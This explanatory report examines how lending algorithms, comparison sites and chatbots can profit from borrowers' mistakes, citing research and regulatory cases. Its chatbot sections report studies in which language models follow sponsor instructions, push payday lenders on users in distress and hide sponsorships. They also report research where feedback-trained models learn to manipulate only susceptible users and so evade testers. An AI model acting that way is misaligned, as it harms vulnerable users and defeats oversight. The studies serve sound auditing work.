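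Rules on fees can remove the gain directly. If the law capped total charges at $150, the introductory loan would earn no more from the second borrower than the flat loan. A cap on late fees alone might leave the lender free to earn the same money through interest, and it would learn which charges were still profitable by retraining its model. The US requirement that issuers consider a card customer's ability to pay seems to be a weak restraint, since Bord and colleagues cite research finding that it generally doesn't stop issuers from raising credit limits.

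Bar-Gill also expects perceived unfairness to limit personal pricing, because customers get angry when they learn that someone else paid less for the same thing. This probably restrains lenders less, since borrowers seldom see each other's offers, and when they do, a lender can often attribute the difference to credit risk.

### The same technique used to help customers

Predicting how a person will respond to an offer can also help identify who would benefit from it. *Do Savings Nudges Cause Borrowing?* (Medina and Pagel, 2022) studies an experiment by Banorte, a Mexican bank where Medina worked at the time. For seven weeks in the fall of 2019, the bank sent nearly 2.7 million customers messages, by text and at cash machines, encouraging them to save. One message read, in part, "Don't withdraw all your money on payday." The bank randomly picked about 375,000 other customers to receive no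 messages.

Medina and Pagel then used 161 facts about each customer, such as past balances and card interest, to predict how much the messages would increase that customer's savings. Their method, a causal forest, sorts customers into groups with similar records and compares those who got messages with those who didn't. It does this 2,000 times, using some customers to form the groups and others to measure the effect. If the same customers were used for both, a few who happened to receive a windfall could make their group look as if it had responded strongly.

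The messages raised savings by 6.1 percent, or 1,948 pesos (about $208, adjusted for local prices), among credit card holders in the top quarter for predicted response. These customers spent less and showed no sign of borrowing more on their cards to save. The bank's data had made it possible to identify people whom a simple message could help to save.

The messages helped some customers less than they could have. Customers who already carried card debt saved roughly as much as the others, but they did not use the money to pay off the debt. Banorte's cards charged an average of 35.2 percent a year, while its checking accounts paid nothing. A customer who kept an extra 1,948 pesos in her account could have saved about 57 pesos a month in interest by paying down her card instead. To find the customers who would repay debt because of a message, the bank would have had to train the forest to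 predict reductions in card interest, which is part of the bank's own income.

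## How can a recommender or chatbot come to favour products that cost users more?

The most direct way is through commission. A comparison site lists credit cards from many banks and earns money when a visitor takes one. Suppose one card costs the customer $60 a year and earns the site $40 per sign-up, while another costs $160 a year and earns the site $120. If 10 percent of visitors take the cheaper card when it is listed first, and 6 percent take the expensive one when that is listed first, the site earns an average of $4 per visitor from the cheaper card and $7.20 from the expensive one. A recommender trained to maximize commission will list the expensive card first, even though fewer visitors take it.

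A recommender can also end up favoring costly products even when every product pays the same commission. This can happen if some products look better than they are and keep looking that way for long enough.

### Products that look good for a while

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that offers a user one product at a time. Each product is either good or bad, and the user finds out which by using it. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that something about them hides their faults at first. An earlier version, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023), includes hidden and delayed costs among the things that can make a product glossy, and gives credit cards as an example.

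In the model, a good product never disappoints the user. A bad product without gloss disappoints her at a random moment, with a fixed average wait. A bad product with gloss can't disappoint her until the gloss wears off, which also happens at a random moment. After that, it behaves like any other bad product. If she has one bad experience, she knows for certain that the product is bad, and every month without one makes her more confident that it is good.

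The longer gloss hides a bad product's faults, the less a trouble-free period should raise a user's confidence that her product is good. Suppose half of all products are good, half of the bad ones are glossy, and a bad product without gloss takes a month on average to cause trouble. If gloss lasts two weeks on average, a user who has had no trouble for six months can be more than 99 percent sure that her product is good. If it lasts a year on average, the same six months should raise her confidence only from 50 to 75 percent, because many glossy products would not yet have caused trouble.

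The model compares two situations. In the first, the platform knows no more than the user. In the second, it has records of how similar people reacted to each product, so it can tell which products will be glossy for her. She doesn't realize the platform has this advantage, so she draws no conclusion from what it chooses to offer her. This is her only mistake, since she learns perfectly from her own experience.

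The platform can use its advantage to help or harm the user. Only bad products are glossy, so steering her away from glossy products makes her more likely to get a good one. With the proportions above, a product without gloss has a two-in-three chance of being good, compared with one in two for a product chosen at random. But steering her toward glossy products, all of which are bad, may keep her happy for longer.

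A budgeting app can earn more by recommending a credit card that costs the customer more, if the charge arrives late enough. In a simplified example, the app earns $10 for every month that a customer keeps the card it recommended, and she drops both the card and the app as soon as an unexpected charge appears. A plain card has a two-in-three chance of suiting her, and otherwise produces a surprise charge after one month. A deferred-interest card is certain to bring a large charge later, because she won't clear the balance in time. Over a year, the app can expect to earn about $83 from the plain card. It earns $20 from the deferred-interest card if the charge arrives after two months, and $120 if it arrives after twelve.

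| What the app can predict | When the deferred charge arrives | What the app recommends | Customer's chance of a good card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | After 2 or 12 months | Either card, at random | 33% |
| Which card hides a charge | After 2 months | The plain card | 67% |
| Which card hides a charge | After 12 months | The deferred-interest card | 0% |

The same data can either double a customer's chance of getting a good card or eliminate it, depending on how long the charge takes to arrive. The effect reverses at a delay of a little over eight months.

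Acemoglu and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, in which the platform also sets prices and can offer another product after a bad one. Better prediction helps users when a bad product's superficial appeal fades quickly and harms them when it lasts, but the platform gains in both cases.

They also find that when gloss lasts, a wider choice of products makes users worse off. With the proportions above, a quarter of products are glossy, so the chance that the platform has at least one is 44 percent if it lists two products and 94 percent if it lists ten. In this model, adding lenders to a comparison site may only give it more ways to mislead borrowers, even though a longer list would normally seem more useful to them.

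The platform in the model eventually loses income from recommending a bad product, because the user stops buying it. A comparison site that collects its commission at sign-up avoids this loss. If the borrower's first large charge arrives after ten months, the site already has its money and may never receive any data about the charge. Its recommender would then learn only from who signs up. The site might still lose the borrower's future business, but only if she blames the site rather than the lender for the charge.

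Acemoglu and colleagues offer a theory and don't measure how glossy any real loan is. How glossy a loan is also depends on the borrower. The deferred-interest card is a good product for someone who clears the balance in time, and its appearance doesn't fool someone who expects the back interest when she signs.

### What a photo on a letter is worth

*What's Psychology Worth?* (Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues, 2005) measured how much the design of a loan letter can change borrowing. In the experiment, a South African lender mailed nearly 60,000 letters to its past customers, each offering a loan at a randomly chosen monthly interest rate from 3.25 to 11.75 percent. The lender also randomly varied the design of the letters, which did not affect what the loan would cost. Some letters showed one example loan and others showed several. Some had a photo of a person in the corner, compared the rate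 with competitors' rates or suggested uses for the money.

Because the lender randomized both the interest rate and the design, Bertrand and colleagues could express a design feature's effect as an equivalent change in the rate. If a photo brings in as many extra borrowers as a one-percentage-point rate cut, the photo is worth one point. Features that attracted borrowers were worth almost one point on average.

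One percentage point of monthly interest is a lot of money on these loans. The median loan was 1,000 rand, about $150 at the time, or a third of the borrower's gross monthly income. Most loans ran for four months, with interest charged on the full original sum each month. One point therefore came to 40 rand on a four-month loan of the median size, compared with total interest of 310 to 470 rand at the lender's usual rates.

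More people borrowed when the letter showed a single example loan, and more men borrowed when it included a photo of a woman. Several other features had no significant effect. Inexperience doesn't seem to explain the results, since the median customer had already taken about four loans from this lender. The effects also didn't vary noticeably with income or education, so it would probably have been hard to predict which customers were suggestible from those two facts alone.

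The features seemed to work better when the interest rate was higher, and the extra borrowers they brought in were no more likely to default than others, so a default model would not flag them as riskier. A lender that tested designs could find one that increased take-up, then raise the rate by almost a percentage point and keep about as many customers as before.

The experiment doesn't show that the lender exploited anyone. Nobody asked the borrowers what they expected to pay, and a man who borrowed because of a photo may have known what the loan would cost. The offers were also no worse than the lender's usual ones, and many were much better, so it isn't clear that the same features could persuade people to take a really bad loan.

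### How Credit Karma tested "pre-approved"

A website can run this kind of experiment constantly at almost no expense. The US company Credit Karma lets people monitor their credit scores and recommends other companies' credit cards and loans to them. From February 2018 to April 2021, it told many members that they were "pre-approved" for a card, according to *In the Matter of Credit Karma, LLC*, a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices in the US.

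The company had A/B tested "pre-approved" against a message that gave members "Excellent" odds of approval, and more people clicked on "pre-approved." The public copy of the complaint leaves out the size of the increase, but it cites company documents that attribute the increase to the certainty the word conveyed.

The certainty was false, because the card companies had not yet approved anyone. For many of these offers, they turned down almost a third of applicants. Applying also triggered a credit check, which in many cases lowered the scores of people who were then refused the card. Credit Karma added small print saying that approval wasn't guaranteed but that 90 percent of pre-approved applicants got the card. The FTC also called that figure false or unsubstantiated.

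People at the company knew the wording confused members. In its training materials, the company told customer service staff to expect questions from people who had been "pre-approved" and then refused. One support worker wrote to a member: "If all you have is a good chance then we should call it that."

An A/B test won't reveal this problem if it doesn't count refusals. Suppose 1,000 members see each message, and 100 apply after reading "Excellent" while 130 apply after reading "pre-approved." If the card companies refuse 30 percent of applicants either way, the second message produces 91 new cards instead of 70, and 39 refusals instead of 30. A test that counts only applications and approved cards would favour the second message, even though nine more people end up with a refusal and perhaps a lower credit score. This is one reason an auditor would want to see a firm's test records.

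The FTC announced its complaint in September 2022 and later ordered Credit Karma to pay customers $3 million and stop making such claims. The company denied the allegations, CBS News reported in *Credit Karma tricked customers into thinking they were pre-approved for credit cards*. Credit Karma said it did not use "dark patterns" (designs that trick people into a choice) and that nobody had accused it of charging members unexpected fees.

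The point about fees is fair, and it limits what the case can show about forecasting errors, because members misjudged their chance of getting a card, not what the card would cost them. The tactic also did not come from a model, since people wrote both messages and understood why one of them worked. But a rule of keeping whichever message got more clicks would have selected "pre-approved" even if nobody at the company had known why it worked.

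### Chatbots with a sponsor

A chatbot writes a new answer for every user. Its operator can try to influence those answers by putting a sentence about its sponsors in the system prompt, the standing instructions the chatbot receives before a conversation starts. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how 23 language models respond to such a sentence.

In the first experiment, each model worked as an assistant on a flight-booking site that had sponsorship deals with certain airlines. The user's job and circumstances suggested that they were either well off or poor. The model had to recommend one of two similar flights. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. Most models often recommended the sponsored flight. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83 percent of the time.

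On average, the models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight to well-off users 64 percent of the time and to poorer users 49 percent of the time. Still, 8 of the 23 models recommended it to poorer users more than half the time. The size of the site's commission affected recommendations less consistently than the price difference and the user's wealth did.

Wu and colleagues then tested the models with users who couldn't afford the sponsored flight. When the user could afford only the cheaper flight, the models recommended the sponsored one 21 percent of the time on average. When the user couldn't afford either flight, the rate rose to about 31 percent, even though the sponsored ticket would have put the user deeper in debt. Wu and colleagues link the lower rate in the first case to the models' reasoning that a person is unlikely to buy a ticket they can't afford. If so, some of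 what looks like concern for poorer users may be a judgment about which sale will succeed. Such a judgment would protect users much less in lending, where the customer's lack of money is often the reason for the sale.

In the second experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight that wasn't sponsored. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored alternative in about 94 percent of cases when it reasoned before answering. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight in any model's answers, so an auditor who checked only for accuracy would have passed them all. But among answers that mentioned the sponsored flight, 21 percent on average concealed its price, most of them from older models, and 65 percent didn't disclose the sponsorship.

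The experiment closest to consumer finance concerned payday loans. A user with serious money problems asked for advice, and the system prompt instructed the model to promote well-known payday lenders when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit." The model was therefore free not to mention them. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus suggested a payday lender in 0 to 1 percent of answers. The other nine models in the published results did so in at least 60 percent, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 Next reached 100 percent when they answered with little or no reasoning.

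The four newest models from the large US companies had different weaknesses. The first two columns of figures are for poorer users and models that reasoned first, and count only answers that mentioned the sponsored flight:

| Model | Described the sponsored flight more favorably | Did not disclose the sponsorship | Suggested a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0% | 100% | 0–1% |
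| Gemini 3 Pro | 3% | 74% | 60% or more |
| GPT-5.1 | 18% | 84% | 60% or more |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 93% | 38% | 60% or more |

Claude 4.5 Opus did best on payday loans and on favorable descriptions, but worst on telling users about the sponsor. So a model that does well on one kind of steering may do badly on another. All four models date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones that may behave differently.

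Wu and colleagues treat a suggestion to use a payday lender as harmful in itself. The evidence from Indiana is more mixed. Experienced borrowers there predicted their future borrowing well, and payday loans seemed to benefit borrowers on average. But newcomers underestimated their future borrowing, and someone who hears about a payday lender from a chatbot is more likely to be a newcomer. Wu and colleagues also didn't examine whether the chatbot's answers told users how often people renew these loans, the information that would matter most for their forecasts.

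### Asking for a table

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with mostly different models and also looked for something users could do about the sponsored recommendations. They tested ten models that anyone can download, plus two older OpenAI models from the original study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time on average, and the two OpenAI models did so 53 percent of the time.

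Then they added a sentence to the user's message. It asked the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0 percent for the ten models and to zero for the OpenAI pair. Three other requests also helped:

| What the user asked for | Sponsored recommendations, ten downloadable models | Sponsored recommendations, two OpenAI models |
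|---|---|---|
| No extra request | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel advisor | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Make a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The table may matter less than the paper's title suggests, because the most successful request also told the model to choose by price. Asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked nearly as well on the ten models. Maier and colleagues didn't test a table without the price instruction.

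When the system prompt told GPT-4o to consider only the customer's interests, its rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 45 to 26 percent, while the user's request for a table brought it to zero. Wu and colleagues had found that two newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, recommended the sponsored flight more often in almost every case when the prompt told them whose interests to serve, even if it named only the customer's.

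A borrower would get less out of such a table than a traveler does, because a loan's cost, unlike a flight's price, depends on what the customer does later. In the earlier $1,000 example, a flat loan costs $150, while an introductory offer costs $20 if the borrower repays on time and $290 if she doesn't. If she expects to repay on time, even an unbiased table based on that expectation puts the introductory offer first. Asking for the table removes the sponsor's influence but not her forecasting error. To correct that error, the table would need to show what people like her usually end up paying.

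Maier and colleagues also repeated the payday loan experiment without adding any request from the user. They counted a promotion in all 200 answers from the two OpenAI models and in 958 of 1,000 from the others. These figures are probably too high, because the count was a keyword search that included the phrase "payday loan" and would have picked up answers that warned the user against payday loans. The researchers read 30 random answers and estimated that fewer than 2 percent of the counted promotions were negative mentions. But 30 answers are too few to establish that, since the true rate could be close to 10 percent even if they found no errors.

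The flight results also depended on how the researchers scored the answers. Like Wu and colleagues, they used another language model as a judge. Their first attempt gave a sponsored rate of 4.7 percent, instead of the roughly 65 percent they expected from the original results, because the judge was using up its allotted text on reasoning and returning no verdict. After they fixed this, the rate for the same answers was 47, 65 or 71 percent, depending on which of three models was the judge. With the request for a table, it was below 2 percent with all three. The request therefore seems to reduce steering reliably, but the exact amount of steering without it is much less certain.

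### Steering learned in training

All of this steering came from instructions in the system prompt, which an investigator can read and the operator can edit, so it is fairly easy to find and undo. Steering that a model learns in training is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, so an investigator can't simply read it. It may also be unintended.

A chatbot could come to favour products that cost users more if a company trained it to increase some reward, such as positive ratings from users or completed loan applications. This training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever was rewarded. If users give higher ratings to answers that make a loan sound easy to repay, the model will learn to give such answers, whether or not they are accurate.

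In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and colleagues trained language models to earn positive feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate users to get it. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with almost everyone else. Filtering the training data and adding safety training helped in some cases but made the manipulation subtler in others.

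A made-up example from lending shows why a reward can favor this kind of targeting. Suppose a chatbot can answer a question about a loan honestly or with false reassurance, and earns a reward for each application. The honest answer leads 5 percent of users to apply. The reassuring one leads half of the trusting users to apply, but it puts off some of the others, so that only 4 percent of them do. If 2 users in 100 are trusting, the results per 100 users are:

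| Answers the chatbot gives | Applications per 100 users |
|---|---|
| Honest answers to everyone | 5.0 |
| Reassurance to everyone | 4.9 |
| Reassurance to the 2 trusting users, honest answers to the rest | 5.9 |

The company does slightly worse by misleading every user than by being honest, but clearly better by misleading only the trusting ones, if the model can tell who they are from the way they write. A tester who posed as an ordinary customer would then get honest answers and probably conclude the chatbot was safe.

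Williams and colleagues showed that training can produce this behavior in the laboratory, but their simulated users were not borrowers, and the reward was approval rather than money. Real users would also be less predictable. A signal that appears in 2 percent of conversations could be hard to learn when the reward is a completed application, which is much rarer than a rating.

Training can also work in the user's favor. Claude 4.5 Opus received the same instruction to promote payday lenders as the other models but almost never followed it. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can weigh possible harm to a user before promoting a sponsor's product. The difference presumably comes from how Anthropic trained the model, although the experiment can't show which part of the training caused it.

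### Who pays for financial recommendations in chatbots?

Chatbot companies now have several ways to earn money from what their users buy. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly earning revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year, according to Maier and colleagues. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees these ads on the service's free and low-cost tiers.

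An advertisement might influence a chatbot's answer even if no one tells the chatbot to promote the product. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 medical cases written by physicians. A clearly labeled advertisement for a drug increased how often the models chose it, from 35 to 47.6 percent of answers. If credit card ads have a similar effect, a user would learn from the label that a company had paid for the ad, but not that the ad had changed the advice.

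Financial companies have also built apps that work inside ChatGPT. The most prominent belong to Intuit, which owns Credit Karma and the tax software TurboTax. Intuit's agreement with OpenAI is worth more than $100 million, according to National Mortgage News' *OpenAI–Intuit deal brings financial actions to ChatGPT*. Under the deal, Intuit will also use OpenAI's models more in its own products, so the figure doesn't measure what anyone pays for referring a borrower. OpenAI said the apps would help people find "the right credit products" for their finances. The Credit Karma app is now live, and Intuit says the app gives members credit coaching and personalized offers based on their financial profiles.

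Intuit's finance chief, Sandeep Aujla, told Fortune (2025) that a customer could ask ChatGPT how to get a tax refund early to cover a major expense, and Intuit could suggest filing early or loan options through Credit Karma. Filing early is usually cheaper than borrowing, but a loan is more likely to earn a commission. A person who urgently needs a refund is in a similar position to the user in the payday loan experiment.

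Other companies followed in 2026. LendingTree, a loan comparison site, launched a ChatGPT plug-in for mortgage and refinancing rates in August (PYMNTS, *LendingTree Connects ChatGPT Conversations to Its Financial Services Marketplace*, 2026). PYMNTS reported that the credit bureau Experian and the lenders Synchrony and Klarna were taking a similar approach by the end of that month (*ChatGPT Now Helps You Pick a Credit Card*, 2026). In November, Intuit's chief executive, Sasan Goodarzi, told investors that AI tools were becoming "new front doors for discovery" (PYMNTS, *Intuit CEO Says AI Tools Are New Front Doors for Discovery*, 2026).

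These apps add a second place where steering can happen. The chatbot decides whether to bring in an app, and the app's recommender may then decide which offers to show and in what order. Wu and Maier's experiments covered only the chatbot. Even if the chatbot is neutral, a user who asks it for a comparison table could get one that is accurate but made up of the offers that earn the app the most.

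In December 2026, New York regulators were asking who pays when an AI assistant recommends a credit card or bank account, according to PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026). Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026) describes questions about AI agents that deal directly with consumers, from both financial firms and AI developers.

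The event that triggers payment also matters, because a model trained on revenue will learn to produce more of it. If a lender pays for each click, a false promise of approval can be profitable, as it might have been for Credit Karma. If the lender pays only for approved accounts, training discourages offers to applicants with no chance of approval, but not offers with charges that arrive a year later. If the assistant's owner gets a share of the interest, it earns more from a borrower who repays slowly than from one who repays as planned.

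## Is there a documented case of an algorithm doing this?

A clear case would need evidence that a firm used a model or another automated system, that the system's objective rewarded customers' mistakes, and that the system singled out people likely to make them. Credit card offers, insurance renewals and cash advances each provide part of this evidence. UK insurers come closest to meeting all three conditions, but they seem to have targeted loyal customers on purpose, rather than using models that learned to do this in training.

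### Credit card letters

The best evidence that lenders single people out mostly predates recent advances in machine learning. Ru and Schoar (2020), in *Do credit card companies screen for behavioural biases?*, studied more than 1.3 million credit card offers that US households received between 1999 and 2016. The offers came from Mintel, a market research company that each month pays over 4,000 households to send in every card offer they get by mail.

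Their main analysis covers 849,672 offers and stops in 2007, before the financial crisis and a 2009 law that changed credit card rules. Including later years gave similar results. They had scans of about three quarters of the letters and used software to record where each charge appeared, how large the type was and how hard the text was to read.

Issuers mentioned the late fee on the envelope or first page of only 6 percent of the letters, and the fees they mentioned there tended to be lower. They mentioned a zero introductory rate there in 90 percent of the letters that offered one. So issuers made late fees hard to notice for almost everyone. The evidence that they targeted particular people comes from smaller differences between households.

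Ru and Schoar used education as a stand-in for financial knowledge, and compared households with similar incomes, credit scores and ages. This is how offers to people with graduate degrees differed from offers to people who had not finished high school:

| Feature of the offer | Average across offers | Difference for people with graduate degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Late fee | $33.19 | $0.65 lower |
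| Fee for exceeding the credit limit | $30.16 | $1.18 lower |
| Penalty interest rate after missed payments | 26.13% | 0.28 points lower |
| Low introductory rate | 44% of offers | 4.8 points less common |
| Late fee mentioned at the front | 6% of offers | 2.6 points more common |

The differences in fees are small. A customer who paid late four times a year would pay $2.61 more at the higher fee. The difference in where the fee appeared is larger relative to the small share of letters that put it at the front.

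The pattern doesn't seem to come from banks meeting the needs of households that are short of cash and might want a card that charges little now and more later. An issuer looking for such customers would probably state the later charges clearly and aim the offers at people with low incomes and poor credit. Ru and Schoar found the opposite. Among people with the same education, late fees rose with income, and those with higher credit scores got more offers that relied on later charges. Less educated households were also more likely to receive an offer that was worse in every respect than another from the same bank at the same time. A bank has little reason to send such an offer to someone it expects to compare the two.

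Issuers also seemed to weigh the extra income against the risk of default. When a state made unemployment benefits more generous, people who lost their jobs could more easily keep up their payments. Issuers then increased the share of offers with a low introductory rate by 18.9 percent, raised late fees by 2.7 percent, and moved the fees to less visible parts of the letter. These changes were larger for less educated households. A profit model would probably behave the same way, because a surprise charge is worth more to a lender when the customer is likely to pay it.

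But a marketing department could do all this by hand. Banks buy mailing lists that describe households, and they usually send the same offer to many people. Ru and Schoar saw the offers, but they didn't see how issuers chose the recipients, which recipients accepted, or what those customers later paid. Their study is good evidence of targeting and suggests that the targeting relied on customers' mistakes, but it doesn't show that issuers used a model to do it.

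### A savings app that caused overdrafts

An automated system run by the company Hello Digit harmed its customers. The company's app cost $5 a month and was meant to help people save. Its algorithm estimated how much a customer could spare from her checking account and moved that money to an account in Hello Digit's name. The company promised that the tool "never transfers more than you can afford" and offered a "no overdraft guarantee," under which it would repay any overdraft fees the tool caused.

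In August 2022 the CFPB found that these promises were deceptive. The transfers routinely overdrew customers' accounts, and Hello Digit received complaints about this every day. Customers had made nearly 70,000 requests for reimbursement since 2017, and the company often refused to pay. The CFPB ordered it to pay a $2.7 million penalty and at least $68,145 to customers it had refused to reimburse, according to the CFPB's *Hello Digit, LLC*. The $68,145 leaves out customers who never asked for their money back, so it doesn't measure the total harm.

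The overdraft fees went to the customers' banks, so Hello Digit did not profit from them, and each overdraft should have cost it a reimbursement. The law firm Goodwin (2022) reports that the CFPB blamed "limitations" in the algorithm. The algorithm misjudged customers' balances, which is different from finding customers who make mistakes and profiting from them.

Hello Digit had a reason to transfer too much, because it kept a significant part of the interest on customers' savings after saying that it wouldn't. If it had trained the algorithm to maximize the savings it held, the algorithm might have learned to leave checking accounts too low. The CFPB's finding about interest was that the company had broken its promise, not that it had trained the algorithm this way.

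The company also earned subscription fees from people who might have left if they had known about the overdrafts. In that sense it did profit from a wrong forecast. But those customers were wrong because they believed a guarantee, so this was mainly deception.

### Insurers that predicted loyalty

There is better evidence of how insurers use predictions about their customers than of how lenders do. Most US states require car insurers to base prices on risk and to file their pricing plans with a regulator. In 2013 Allstate, a large insurer, filed a plan in Maryland after recalculating each customer's risk. It had found that more than half of its customers there were paying too much.

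Allstate did not propose to move everyone straight to the new price. It planned to adjust premiums gradually, using a "retention model" that predicted how likely customers were to stay if their price changed. The Markup (2020), a news organization that investigates technology, analyzed the 92,792 policies in the filing. Customers who already paid more than about $1,884 for six months could face increases of up to 20 percent, while the limit for most others was about 5 percent. Nobody would get a discount of more than half a percent. Four customers show how this would have worked:

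| Customer | Current six-month premium | Change due under the new risk model | Change Allstate proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 32 | $2,617 | +$568 | +$522 |
| Man, 32 | $814 | +$178 | +$39 |
| Woman, 45 | $1,500 | −$807 | −$3 |
| Man, 36 | over $7,500 | −$3,772 | −$26 |

The Markup's name for the result, a "suckers list," fits only part of the plan. The first man would have had a much bigger increase than the second, but he would still have paid slightly less than Allstate thought his risk justified. The people who would have overpaid were those due a discount. The median customer in this group was paying $150 too much and would have received a discount of $1.92. But the plan held down discounts for everyone in the group, so it did not single out the people least likely to notice.

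Maryland rejected the plan in 2014 as discriminatory, and it never took effect there. Allstate says that it withdrew the filing, that its plans comply with the law, and that this one aimed to "minimize customer disruption." The Markup (2020) reported that Allstate's pricing plans in at least 10 other states mentioned a retention model. In California, experts have since accused Allstate of overcharging customers it considered loyal by about $1 billion over a decade, according to The Markup (2022). Their accusation appears in documents filed with a judge and is not a ruling.

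Staying with an insurer is not necessarily a mistake. A customer may know that she could save $150 by switching and decide that it isn't worth an afternoon of her time. The extra premium is exploitation only if it depends on her not knowing how much she could save.

The UK evidence is stronger on this point. *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) summarizes what the FCA found in home and motor insurance. Most firms used complex pricing techniques to identify the customers least likely to switch, and factored this into their prices. Those customers' premiums then rose year after year. Many customers did not know that insurers did this, and those who paid high premiums were less likely to understand how renewing affected their price. The FCA estimated that 6 million policyholders paid high prices in 2018 and would have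 saved £1.2 billion, or about £200 each, if they had paid the average price for their risk.

Since January 2022, the FCA has banned insurers from charging a renewing customer more than they would charge an equivalent new one. Chan and colleagues, who work for the FCA, compared prices before and after the ban:

| Market | Average gap before the ban | Average gap after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Existing customers paid £95 more | Existing customers paid £49 more |
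| Motor | New customers paid £21 more | New customers paid £109 more |

The FCA wanted the wider gap in motor insurance, because new customers there are riskier on average and should pay more. Their average premium rose by £111, while existing customers' rose by £23. This fits Gabaix and Laibson's model, since insurers now had less profit from loyal customers to spend on attracting new ones. But inflation was also pushing prices up. After accounting for it and other influences, Chan and colleagues estimate that the reforms cut the average motor premium by £6.63. They found no clear effect on the average home premium.

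UK insurers predicted which customers would stay, used the predictions to raise prices, and earned more from people who often didn't understand what renewing cost them. A model trained only on profit might have found the same customers, because people who accept repeated price rises are profitable. But the insurers already knew that loyalty was valuable and built their pricing around it.

### Cash-advance apps

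Official actions against cash-advance apps are closer to consumer lending, and two of them involve an algorithm or a claim about one. FloatMe charged $1.99 a month and promised advances of up to $50, but new customers could get only $20. When they asked for more, the company told them that an algorithm could raise their limit over time. The FTC alleged that there was no such algorithm, and that a supervisor had admitted in an email that the claim was "a lie." Under a January 2024 court order, FloatMe had to pay $3 million for refunds and keep records of its A/B tests.

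The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) describes an AI system at Cleo AI that scored each user's risk from information such as bank records, and determined whether to offer an advance and how much. Cleo advertised advances of up to $250. It told users only that they were eligible before they paid for a subscription, and they found out the amount after signing up for $5.99 or $14.99 a month.

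From March 2023 until Cleo learned of the FTC's investigation, only 0.3 percent of the people who got an advance on the cheaper plan qualified for the full $250. Most people on that plan got less than $45. Same-day delivery cost another $3.99 to $9.99, and the money still might not arrive until the next day. At times, these fees made up more than a third of Cleo's annual revenue.

Suppose a new subscriber pays $5.99 for the first month and $3.99 to get her advance quickly. The fees would be about 4 percent of a $250 advance, but about 25 percent if she gets only $40. She might have borrowed elsewhere if she had known this before subscribing.

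Cleo therefore seems to have profited from customers' forecasting errors. But according to the FTC, the errors came from Cleo's advertisements and the order of its screens, which people had designed. The model calculated the amount of each advance, which Cleo withheld until users had paid. One employee asked whether Cleo could show users the amount first, then joked about going to "hide in a bunker" for asking. A lender that was only trying to limit its losses would also offer small advances.

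It would have been a learned trick if Cleo had trained the model to choose the advance that earned the most fees from each user. Such a model might learn that some people will keep paying $5.99 a month for $20 advances, and offer them nothing larger. Cleo's staff might not know which users it was treating this way, or why.

The FTC instead accused Cleo of misleading users about the size and speed of advances and making it hard to cancel. Until late 2023, users who still owed money could not cancel their subscriptions and had to keep paying the monthly fee. Cleo agreed to pay $17 million. In October 2026 the FTC was sending customers more than $15.8 million in refunds, according to *FTC Returns More Than $15.8 Million to Consumers* (2026).

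Some other recent cases also concern design or price. In November 2024 the FTC sued Dave, another cash-advance company, alleging that it misled users about the size of advances, charged undisclosed fees and took "tips" without users' consent. The Justice Department later took over the case and added Dave's chief executive as a defendant. According to Banking Dive, Dave called the lawsuit government overreach based on inaccuracies and said it had dropped tips and express fees for new members.

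In 2026 Colorado's attorney general accused another provider, EarnIn, of making illegal payday loans with APRs of 1,000 percent or more, according to Law360's *Colo. AG Accuses EarnIn Of Making Illegal Payday Loans*. Baltimore has sued Dave over its interest rates. Dave argues that the city has exceeded its powers, according to Law360's *Payday Lender Says Baltimore Oversteps Its Power With Suit*. An illegal rate alone doesn't show that an algorithm profited from customers' mistakes, because a lender can charge one without using a model to set it, and customers may know what they are paying.

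### Online borrowers who looked safe

If a lender's model learned to find people who misjudge their borrowing, its customers might look safe when they applied but struggle to repay later. *Fintech Borrowers* (Di Maggio and Yao, 2019) found this pattern among customers of online lenders such as LendingClub. The study used credit bureau records for about 1.9 million people who took out personal loans from online lenders or banks between 2012 and 2016.

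The online lenders' customers had higher incomes, lived in richer areas and had missed fewer payments. But their loans were about 2.4 percent more likely to become delinquent than bank loans on the same terms to people with similar credit records. When Di Maggio and Yao compared different loans to the same person, the figure fell to 1.3 percent, so some of the gap seems to come from differences between online and bank borrowers.

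Di Maggio and Yao think the main difference is impatience. Many people say they take out personal loans to pay off expensive card debt, but the online lenders' customers spent part of the money on other things. They were also more likely to carry card debt from month to month, which other research links to present bias. The problems after borrowing were concentrated among people who did this.

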